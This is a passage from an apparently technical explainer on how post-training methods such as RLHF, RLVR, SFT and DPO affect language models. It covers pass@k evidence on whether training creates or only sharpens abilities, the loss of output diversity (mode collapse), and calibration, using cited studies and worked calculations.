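In one problem, 43 children try out for a basketball team and 26 get called back. The base model immediately answered that 21 children missed out, which is wrong. When the small model supplied openings such as "Sure, I'd" and "So, let's", the base model worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, 17.

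This supports the part of the hypothesis that concerns knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter chat model solved only a quarter of the problems by itself, so most of the combined system's ability must have come from the base model. The base model's own score of 10.0% may understate its ability, because the grading used the last number in the reply and a base model may keep writing after it has answered. But "superficial" is a poor word for a change that more than quadruples the number of problems solved. Very few tokens also determine whether the model refuses a request, and therefore whether the user gets an answer.

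On the maths problems, Llama-2-70B and its chat version mostly agreed where the base model was confident, but disagreed more than 90% of the time at positions where the base model's top choice had a probability below 0.1. The formula for the RLHF target implies the same pattern. If the reference model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the second overtakes the first only if its value is higher by more than 4.6β. With probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25, a difference of about 0.18β is enough.

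These chat models date from 2023 and 2024, before long runs of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems became common. The percentages are therefore a weak guide to current reasoning models, which have had much more training meant to change how they solve problems.

### When is an answer out of reach?

A softmax gives every token some probability, so in principle a base model could produce any reply, including a correct proof of an unsolved conjecture. Whether training adds an ability therefore depends on how many attempts we allow the starting model. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand has about a 1% chance of turning up in ten attempts and is almost certain to turn up in ten thousand.

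Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call the behaviours a model can produce within a practical budget its "accessible support". Training elicits an ability if it makes behaviour within that support more reliable, and creates one if it brings new behaviour within reach. Their theoretical argument implies that the training method alone doesn't determine which of these happens. SFT can create an ability if the examples come from a stronger model or a long search, and reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty may only raise the probability of replies the model already produced occasionally.

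The usual measurement is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Researchers don't know $p$, so they draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random choice of $k$ from those $n$ includes a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

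If 4 of 128 answers to a problem are correct, pass@1 is 3% and pass@32 is 69%. The researchers then average these scores over all the problems in a test.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@32. For example, on a two-problem test, the base model might solve each problem in 10% of attempts, while the trained model always solves the first and never solves the second. Average pass@1 then rises from 10% to 50%, but pass@32 falls from about 97% to 50%.

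| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 32 | 97% | 50% |

The trained model is five times as accurate as the base model on a single attempt, but further attempts don't improve its score. It no longer solves the second problem, which lowers its score by only 5 percentage points at k = 1, because the base model rarely solved that problem, but by almost half of the total score at k = 32.

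### Evidence that training narrows what a model can solve

Yue and colleagues made this comparison influential in 2025. According to the summary in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), they found that models trained with RLVR clearly beat their base models on a single attempt, but the advantage often disappeared when both were given enough attempts. On this view, RLVR makes a model more likely to produce successful lines of reasoning it was already capable of, but doesn't give it new ones.

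Maths benchmarks can overstate the base model's ability in such a comparison, because many of them check only the final answer. Answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 63% chance of answering a question correctly within 1,000 attempts. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares 14 base models with their post-trained versions on tasks that require calling tools over several turns, such as finding a product on a simulated shopping site. The tests also check intermediate actions, and each model gets up to 128 attempts per task.

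The base models still caught up in most settings. On the shopping tasks, the post-trained version of Google's Gemma 4 31B solved 56% within 128 attempts, while the base model solved more than 85%. The next table sorts those tasks by how often each model succeeded.

| Outcome over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30.0% |
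| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Training had pushed tasks towards both extremes, as in the two-problem example. This model's curves crossed after about three attempts, but those for the smallest Gemma 4 hadn't crossed by 128 attempts. Oh and colleagues suggest that larger base models have more successful strategies to lose.

To do this well, the base models needed a simple general prompt and software that accepted loosely formatted tool calls. On one of the three benchmarks, this help raised the average share of tasks solved within 32 attempts from 15% to 49%. The post-trained models used each benchmark's standard set-up because the extra help made them worse. They also ran with their long reasoning mode turned off. It is therefore fairer to say that base models can reach these solutions with a little scaffolding than to call them ready-made agents.

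Oh and colleagues also propose a single number for the effect. They first measure how much a model gains from extra attempts, relative to its room for improvement:

$$S(K) = \frac{\text{pass@}K - m}{1 - \text{pass@}1}$$

Here $m$ is the average of the model's scores from pass@1 to pass@(K − 1). The "sharpening tax" is the base model's $S$ minus the post-trained model's. At K = 128, it was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The tax can be positive even when the trained model scores higher at every number of attempts. For example, if the base model climbs steadily from 10% to 60% and the trained model from 60% to 70%, their values of $S$ are about 0.28 and 0.13.

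The developers of these models haven't fully disclosed how they trained them, so the loss may come partly from SFT or preference training. In separate experiments, Oh and colleagues also found a loss after reinforcement learning on a single kind of task. They reduced it by raising the sampling temperature during training on prompts that were hard for the model and lowering it on easy ones. Models trained this way solved more tasks under repeated sampling and were more accurate on a single attempt, so at least part of the loss depends on how developers run the training.

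### Evidence that reward does more than sharpen

"Sharpening" has two meanings in this debate. One is making the model's most likely outputs even more likely, without any information about which answers are correct. The other is making correct answers more frequent, provided the model could already produce them.

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) trained the same small models with the same reinforcement learning procedure under two different rewards. One reward was 1 for a right answer. The other tested sharpening alone, using the log-probability of the reply under the starting model, which favours replies that model already found likely, whether right or wrong. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on 500 maths problems.

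| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.3% |
| Rewarding likely replies, best checkpoint | 63.5% |
| Rewarding likely replies, end of training | 19.6% |
| Rewarding right answers, end of training | 66.9% |
| Beam search on the starting model, no training | 69.2% |

Rewarding likely replies improved the model's accuracy for a while, then sharply reduced it, because the most likely replies are short. If every token has a log-probability of −0.1, a reply of 10 tokens scores −1 and one of 200 tokens scores −20, so training favours replies that leave out the working. Scoring replies of a fixed length raised final accuracy from 19.6% to 60.0%.

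Beam search did best on these problems, so sharpening can produce gains as large as those from task reward when problems are fairly easy. On harder competition problems, with a newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, beam search did worse than ordinary sampling, and rewarding right answers gave the best results. Rewarding right answers also raised pass@k at the values of k that Mittal and colleagues tested. Their results count against the idea that reinforcement learning merely makes a model more confident, but are compatible with Yue and colleagues' view, which concerns correct answers that the starting model rarely produces.

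*KARL* challenges that view more directly. The researchers scored each attempt at writing a biomedical report and recorded the highest score among k attempts. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, a single attempt by the trained model scored as well as the best of eight by the starting model, and the best of two beat the starting model's best of 16. Scores rose at every k, whereas pure sharpening would have raised them mainly at small k.

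For a different task, finding one person or thing that satisfied several conditions, the researchers sorted the prompts by how often the starting model solved them in 16 attempts. They left the prompts it had never solved and those it had always solved out of the training. After training, the model solved 37.2% of the never-solved prompts at least once, and it could still solve all the always-solved ones.

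Sixteen attempts is a small number for deciding that a model cannot solve a prompt. A model that solves a prompt 2% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in 72% of tests. A second test of the starting model, with no training in between, would then record a success on 28% of such prompts. Some of the 37.2% may therefore be due to chance, and testing the starting model twice would have shown how much. In many of the comparisons by Oh and colleagues, the base model overtook the trained one only when given more than 16 attempts.

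The studies also had different starting points. Mittal and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, and Databricks started from one that could already carry out searches, while Oh and colleagues compared models before and after all post-training. If SFT removes some solutions and reinforcement learning later restores or adds others, both sets of results can be correct. Qu cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues that suggest this. Reinforcement learning applied directly to partly pre-trained models could raise pass@k even at large k, but SFT followed by reinforcement learning tended to sharpen the distribution.

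### How the starting probability limits learning

In the experiments by Clay and colleagues described earlier, models learned to produce an exact film quotation only if they already produced it often enough. The researchers also used SFT to raise the quotation's starting probability, so the same model can be compared at different starting probabilities.

| Model | Chance of the quotation before | After right-or-wrong reward |
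|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, after SFT on the quotation | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Qwen3-1.7B's small size wasn't the obstacle, since it could learn the quotation almost perfectly once it had a higher starting probability. The largest model learned nothing because it never produced the quotation. If training samples eight replies at a time, a model with a 3.52% starting chance of producing the quotation will do so at least once in about 25% of groups, while a model with a 0.48% chance will do so in about 4%. In every other group, all eight replies get the same reward, apart from any adjustment for length, so the model learns nothing about the quotation from them.

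Clay and colleagues then replaced the right-or-wrong reward with one that gave partial credit. They counted the edits $D$ needed to turn the output into the quotation and set the reward to $1 - D/n$, where $n$ is the length of the longer text. For example, if the target were "cat", the output "cart" would need one edit and earn 0.75. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.48% to 48.8%.

They did the same with one AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy the equation $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$ (the answer is 117). Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy started at 3.92% and reached only 10.2% when the reward depended on the final answer. A second model then gave partial credit for five steps, such as factorising the equation and subtracting one from the count because (0, 0) makes both factors zero. Accuracy rose to 92.2%, and some of the successful solutions combined steps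 differently from the reference solution.

A starting probability of about 4% was enough for the quotation but too low for the maths problem, so no single threshold applies to every task. After the researchers trained the model to suppress the correct answer, reducing its probability to zero, the model never recovered it, even with partial credit. Its average reward on the maths problem did rise to about 0.6, which is the reward for either completing all five steps without reaching the right answer or giving the near-miss answer of 118.

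Clay and colleagues conclude that the limits Yue and colleagues found come from sparse rewards, and that a dense reward can teach behaviour with negligible support in the base model. Sparse rewards do explain a good deal, because training with only a right-or-wrong reward can amplify only the successes it samples, and the results then look like sharpening. Whether a dense reward can do what they claim depends on what "negligible" means. A model that produces a quotation 0.48% of the time has a 99% chance of producing it within 1,000 attempts, and one that solves the AIME problem 3.92% of the time has a 99% chance of solving it within 128. By the pass@k standard, both models could already do the task. The partial-credit reward for the maths problem also required knowing its solution in advance, and the researchers tested the model on the same problem they had trained it on.

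### Combining skills the model already has

Qu tested something closer to a new ability, with two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Qu used SFT to teach three small models each operation separately, until they performed both almost perfectly. None of the models solved any of 150 new problems that required combining two to four operations in sequence, even with 64 attempts per problem.

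Qu then applied GRPO, rewarding only fully correct solutions. The two Qwen models stayed at zero, while Gemma-3-1B solved 47.6% of problems on a single attempt and 50.0% within 64 attempts. According to its logs, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts before the reinforcement learning began. Most likely, those rare successes gave training something to reinforce, and the improvement spread to problems the model had never solved because it uses the same weights for every prompt.

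This is better evidence of a new ability than a rise from 0.48%, although 64 attempts can't rule out a very small starting probability. It also shows why a model's results on one set of problems can be misleading about what it will learn from another.

After SFT on worked examples of 100 combined problems, Qwen3-1.7B solved 18.0% of the test problems within 64 attempts, and reinforcement learning raised this to 48.2%. After SFT on 300 examples, it already solved 89.3% within 64 attempts, which left little to gain on that measure, but reinforcement learning still raised its single-attempt accuracy from 75.1% to 98.8%. The same algorithm appeared to add an ability in the first case and mainly to sharpen an existing one in the second. Qu concludes that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the starting model can already do. The models and tasks were tiny, and the experiments don't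 establish that measuring separate skills predicts the outcome better than measuring full solutions.

### Better scores from random rewards

A higher score after reinforcement learning doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the reward. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that some Qwen models improved at maths even with random rewards. Clay and colleagues reproduced this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 maths prompts. When they trained it on 10,000 varied chat prompts instead, the model barely improved on one maths benchmark and got worse on the other.

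One explanation for the gain from random rewards is that the starting model already favours correct reasoning on these prompts, so its common replies receive most of the rewards and become more common. The basic policy gradient formula doesn't predict this steady drift, because a purely random reward gives every reply an average advantage of zero. The drift must come from chance differences between samples or from details of the algorithm.

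Random rewards harmed OLMo 3, which lacked the same head start in maths. Training with them on 100 maths prompts cut its GSM8K score from 86% to about 32%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from about 65% to 62%. Training with them on 10,000 mixed prompts damaged all the abilities measured. The harm appeared later in models that had been through SFT, and later still after DPO, so these earlier training stages made the output distribution more resistant to noise.

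### What carries over to RLHF

The measurements by Yue, Mittal, Clay and Qu concern RLVR, where a program or a known solution determines the reward. The Databricks agents also trained on questions with reference answers. Oh and colleagues studied whole post-training pipelines, which mix several methods. Only the token comparisons include models for which RLHF was a main stage, and they don't separate its effects from those of SFT.

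The dependence on sampling does carry over to RLHF, which also updates the model on replies it has written. Li and Liu apply their distinction to RLHF because, under its target distribution, a rare reply needs a large advantage in reward to become common. According to Li and Liu, the base model already produces the desired behaviour fairly reliably in much instruction-following and stylistic training, which fits the small number of shifted tokens in Llama-2-chat.

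Groups in which every reply fails are less of a problem for RLHF, because a reward model gives a graded score to any text. One of eight bad replies usually scores higher than the others, and training can reinforce it. RLHF is closer here to the partial-credit experiments than to the right-or-wrong ones. But Clay and colleagues designed their partial credit around a known solution, while a reward model's scores are least reliable for replies unlike those the raters saw. A series of small improvements in score can therefore lead the model to a new behaviour that people wouldn't have preferred.

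The pass@k results are harder to apply to requests for a poem or for advice, which have no correct answer. The highest reward among k replies would reflect how the reward model scores replies as much as the language model's ability. The closest equivalent of lower coverage for these requests is less variety in the replies.

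## Why do a chat model's answers vary less, and can its confidence be trusted?

A chat model's answers vary less than its base model's because the later stages of training concentrate probability on a few kinds of reply. Researchers call this mode collapse when many other replies would have been acceptable. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), five separate requests for a joke about coffee all produce the same joke. This concentration also tends to make a chat model overconfident, so its probabilities are a less reliable guide to whether it is right than the base model's were.

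### How a small majority becomes near-certainty

A chat model's answers vary less partly because RLHF aims for a distribution in which a gap in reward between two replies becomes an exponential gap in probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, by GX-Chen and colleagues, gives β = 0.001 as an example of a weak KL penalty, where β is the penalty's weight. At that setting, an advantage of 0.01 points multiplies a reply's relative probability by about 22,000. Even a perfect optimiser would therefore produce a collapsed distribution, because that is the optimum of the objective. The paper also shows that swapping the two distributions inside the KL penalty often fails to prevent this, although many researchers had expected it to preserve more variety.

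Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what this does to disagreement among raters. Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A to reply B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap that matches their choices is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. The target distribution then has

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

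With β = 0.1, the last factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the reference model gave the two replies equal probability, the trained model would give reply A 58 times out of 59, which is about 98%. The table shows the target probability of A for other majorities and penalties, again starting from equal probabilities.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
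| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

The model matches the raters' split only at β = 1, but Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. Real training runs often stop before reaching the target, so a finished model may be less extreme than the target.

Magnifying a majority preference is sometimes useful. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement probably came from careless or random choices. A model that follows the majority filters out such noise. But the comparisons look the same whether 60% of people firmly prefer A or everyone leans slightly towards A, so the reward model can't separate noise from real differences of opinion.

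The magnification can also hurt problem-solving. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem that can be solved only with coordinates, while 60% of the preferred examples use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. A model that still used coordinates 40% of the time would have a 99% chance of trying them at least once in ten attempts, but the chance would fall to 16% if the model used them only 1.7% of the time.

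Researchers disagree about which part of the training objective makes answers vary less. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames the average reward and treats the KL penalty as counteracting it. Both accounts are consistent with the same formula. The reward pushes the model towards collapse and the penalty resists it, but a single number, β, controls both how close the model stays to the reference model and how evenly it spreads probability. A developer who lowers β so that the model can learn something new therefore also strengthens every preference the model already has.

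### Raters prefer familiar wording

If two jokes earn the same reward, the target keeps whatever ratio they had under the reference model. Reward gaps alone therefore don't explain why one of many equally good jokes should take over. Zhang and colleagues propose that raters break the tie by favouring typical text, as psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. They write the reward as

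$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the reply's real usefulness, ε is noise, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the target gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Among equally useful replies, the bias raises the reference probabilities to a power above 1. A low temperature has the same effect, but on single tokens instead of whole replies.

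Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of replies in HelpSteer, a public dataset in which raters score correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The two replies in each pair had the same correctness score, but raters still tended to find the more probable one more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two large base models supplied the probabilities.

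With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7. A joke that was twice as likely as an equally good one would become about 100 times as likely. This is only a rough guide, because the researchers estimated α from per-token probabilities, while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply. The pairs were also matched only on correctness. Familiar wording may be clearer, so raters who reward it may partly be rewarding usefulness. There is good evidence that raters prefer familiar wording, but it is less certain how much of the lost variety this preference explains.

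### Where OLMo 3 lost its variety

Both explanations concern preference data, but a model can lose much of its variety before it reaches the preference stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed this through 13 checkpoints of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers have released its weights after every stage, together with the training data. The checkpoints belong to three lines that share one base model:

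- The Think line learned to reason from about 2.3 million worked solutions that two other models had written. DPO and then reinforcement learning followed.
- The Instruct line started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint. It then had its own SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without the written reasoning, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.
- The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

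The researchers sampled 16 replies to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths, stories and questions about contested values. To measure how much the replies varied in meaning, they used a separate network that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, then averaged the distance between every pair of the 16 lists. They removed the Think models' written reasoning first, so the scores describe only the final answers. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

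| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from imitation, before any preference data was used. DPO, the stage that used preferences, removed 23% in one line and 4% in the other. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, not RLHF, so its small effect doesn't show that reinforcement learning against a reward model would preserve variety.

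Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different patterns to the training data. Examples from two related teachers cover a narrow range of replies, so a model that imitates them well also becomes narrow, leaving little variety for DPO to remove. The Instruct line's SFT figure is a net result: training started from a checkpoint that had already lost 62%, and the broader examples restored some variety. The comparison supports this explanation, but it can't separate the effect of the data sources from the other differences between the two lines.

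Some tasks showed large losses of diversity that are not visible in the average over all 15. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct line's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. On questions about contested values, the final Think model had 78% less diversity than the base model.

The variety that remains is often in the wording. When the Think model wrote stories, a measure of variety in word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Two such stories might share few sentences but have much the same plot. A judging model preferred the Think and Instruct stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the variety in their stories, but the judging model preferred those stories to the base model's only about half the time.

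Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the loss of variety. When they made the Think models skip the reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18%, but variety didn't recover. The narrowing is in the weights and doesn't depend on the format of the reply.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas?

A model that stops making mistakes loses variety for a good reason, since there are many ways to be wrong. To separate this loss from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both over all 16 replies and over only the correct ones. Suppose diversity falls from 0.40 to 0.20 over all replies and from 0.25 to 0.13 over the correct ones. The drop among correct replies is 0.12, or 60% of the overall drop of 0.20, and the remaining 40% comes from removing wrong answers.

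In the measured results, narrowing among correct replies made up 83% of the loss of variety on a test of following formatting instructions, 57 to 64% on maths, and 38% and under 10% on two sets of programming problems. The method needs at least two correct replies to a prompt, so a weak model's figure may come mostly from the easier prompts.

Less variety makes repeated sampling less useful. One common technique, voting, is to draw several answers and return the most frequent. Voting over 16 answers per problem raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points. The Think model gained only 0.4 points, but it was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve. Two models that were both right about 49% of the time on an algebra test give a fairer comparison. The one with twice the diversity among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7. On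 TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, voting made every model worse because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

### Does preference training always narrow the replies?

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) comes closer to isolating RLHF by comparing models after SFT with models that had also been through PPO. PPO made summaries less varied, both across repeated replies to one prompt and across different prompts. It also made the models better on inputs unlike their training data. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), the same study found no meaningful difference in diversity for instruction following.

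Kirk and colleagues used the SFT model as their baseline, so their comparison leaves out any diversity already lost during SFT. The OLMo 3 study includes that loss but has no stage with a learned reward model. In more recent experiments in *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026), RLHF again reduced diversity in most but not all settings.

Comparing a chat model with its base model also assumes that the base model had the right amount of variety. Skobelev and colleagues instead compare models with people, using the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent replies to a prompt are the same. If a population splits evenly between two answers, its collision probability is 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.5. A model that gives those answers 90% and 10% of the time has a collision probability of 0.82, which is 1.64 times the population's. A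 ratio above 1 means the model has too little variety, and a ratio below 1 means it has too much.

The study tested four instruction-tuned models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. On three large public surveys, three of the four had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning their answers were much more uniform than people's. On programming problems, measured by the similarity between two solutions, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than the human programmers. Supervised fine-tuning on the human answers moved the ratios closer to 1, whether they started above or below it.

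This fits the OLMo 3 results, where SFT on two teachers' output caused the steepest loss of variety. SFT moves a model towards the variety of its examples, whether high or low. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A divergence of 0.01 nats, for example, allows a gap of at most 0.1. The experiments used small models and narrow tasks, so they don't show how common excess variety is in large chat models.

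### What temperature and prompting can restore

Raising the temperature restores variety when the answer is a single token. In the 60% example, a temperature of 10 would turn odds of 58 to 1 back into 1.5 to 1, if A and B were the only tokens in the vocabulary. In a long reply, the higher temperature applies at every step and makes nonsense more likely along with good alternatives.

Suppose a model gives a sensible token a 99.9% probability at each position and a nonsensical one 0.1%. A reply of 200 tokens then has an 18% chance of containing nonsense. Sampling at a temperature of 1.4 raises the chance of nonsense to 0.7% per token and 76% per reply. Slocum and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they sampled short stories from a DPO-trained model at that temperature. One story began normally, then turned into fragments of code and stray names.

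Prompting can restore more of the lost variety. In a method called verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues ask the model for several replies at once, each with a probability, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". This helps because the most likely list of five contains five different jokes, while the most likely answer to a request for one joke is the same each time. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of an ordinary request and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

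Most of the benefit of verbalized sampling seems to come from asking for a list of answers, and the request for probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for every possible answer. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8% with the plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

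Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the failure of removing the reasoning that changes at inference alone can't solve the problem, but they didn't test requests for lists. The results are compatible if training narrows the model's replies to an ordinary request more than it narrows what the model can produce when asked differently.

Training can also weaken a model's ability to answer from a different side when instructed to. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained three models to favour one side of questions about cultural values, such as individual choice against the interests of the group. With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. As training went on, they also became worse at following an explicit instruction to answer from the other side. This decline appeared first in multiple-choice questions and later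 in free text.

In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view. Further training on identification alone restored much of the ability to follow the instruction and left the default answers mostly unchanged. Real post-training usually combines many objectives and values, while this experiment pushed each model towards one side of a single kind of disagreement, although some RLHF runs included dissent, with 25% or 45% of the labels flipped. Still, the experiment shows that a narrow default and an inability to leave it are separate problems, and that a better prompt may fix only the narrow default.

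### Changing what training rewards

Other remedies change the objective. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two terms with separate strengths. One, with strength β, keeps replies close to what the reference model finds likely. The other, with strength α (unrelated to the typicality bias), rewards spreading probability widely. The new target is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\; e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

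When α equals β, this is ordinary RLHF. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the 60% majority becomes 88% instead of 98%. Doubling α in this way works like a temperature of 2 on whole replies, so it keeps their order of likelihood, and a nonsensical reply stays less likely than a sensible one. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, raising α gave more variety for a given loss of quality than raising the ordinary temperature did. Quality still fell when α was high, and the best results came from settings between ordinary RLHF and one that faithfully reproduces the raters' split.

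GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the reward instead. They raise the reward of good replies that the reference model rarely gives, just enough to make all good replies equally probable in the target distribution. If two right answers have reference probabilities of 0.5 and 0.005, and β is 0.1, the rarer one needs an extra 0.1 × ln 100, or 0.46 points. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each reward by the outcome's current probability, so that rare outcomes get more credit each time they appear. Training then aims for probabilities proportional to the rewards, not to their exponentials, so rewards of 2 and 1 lead to probabilities of two thirds and one third.

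Both adjustments depend on knowing which replies are good. For maths, a program can check the answers. A reward model is least reliable on unusual text, so giving extra reward to rare replies that it scores highly may also reinforce its mistakes.

A simpler approach adds a bonus for novelty. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that this made a 2-billion-parameter model's summaries 16.7% more diverse than ordinary RLHF did, and a 7-billion-parameter model's summaries 6.2% more diverse, with similar reward scores. Developers can also change the training data. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that selects rare but high-quality replies.

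### What calibration means

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model is 90% confident on 100 questions and gets 80 right, and 60% confident on another 100 and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, and the groups are the same size, so its expected calibration error is 0.05.

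OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect of post-training on calibration widely known. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the figures compare only the start and end of post-training, which has several stages.

Confidence is easier to measure on multiple-choice questions because a single token carries the whole answer. In open-ended replies, different token sequences can give the same answer, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 replies to each question at temperature 1, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence. If 35 of 50 replies mean Canberra, the confidence is 70%. Mode collapse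 raises this number because nearly all the replies then fall into one group. The model becomes overconfident unless its accuracy rises as much.

More than 650 evaluations covered models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of maths and trivia questions. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many post-trained models weren't, and most of those were overconfident. A comparison of three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model separates the training stages. The base and SFT versions were fairly well calibrated, and the version with DPO was much worse.

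*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same division for Qwen3-4B. SFT reduced the calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable. So SFT can improve calibration and, as in OLMo 3, reduce variety. These effects are compatible because a model can be correctly confident about a fact and still have learned only one way to tell a story.

Written reasoning worsens calibration even without post-training. On maths problems, base models that worked through the steps were underconfident. Their most frequent answer was almost always right, but it made up only a modest share of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that a model can match its confidence to its accuracy only if it can predict, before it starts writing, which answers it will probably reach. On a hard problem, it can't predict this until it has worked through the steps.

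### Why reward breaks the link with frequency

Consider a large set of questions that a model can't tell apart, each with two possible answers. The first answer is right for 70% of them. The model has to give the first answer the same probability $q$ every time.

Pre-training and SFT minimise the average of −ln(probability of the right answer), which here is

$$-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln (1-q)$$

The average loss is smallest at $q$ = 0.7. Raising $q$ further adds more loss on the 30% of questions where the first answer is wrong than it removes on the others. Minimizing the loss therefore moves the probability towards the true frequency, even though calibration is not an explicit goal of the training.

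Now suppose the model earns a reward of 1 for each right answer. Its average reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

This rises steadily with $q$, so the best choice is $q$ = 1. Always giving the likelier answer produces the most correct answers, but the model then assigns that answer a probability of 1, which no longer reflects the 70%.

A KL penalty reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If the reference model gives the first answer a calibrated probability of 0.7 and β is 0.1, that answer's average reward is 0.4 higher than the other's, which multiplies its odds by $e^4$, or about 55. Its target probability becomes 99.2%, but it is still right 70% of the time. When the reward comes from human preferences, it measures what raters liked, so the link to truth is even weaker. In the 60% example, the model's 98% is neither the share of people who prefer reply A nor the chance that A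 is correct.

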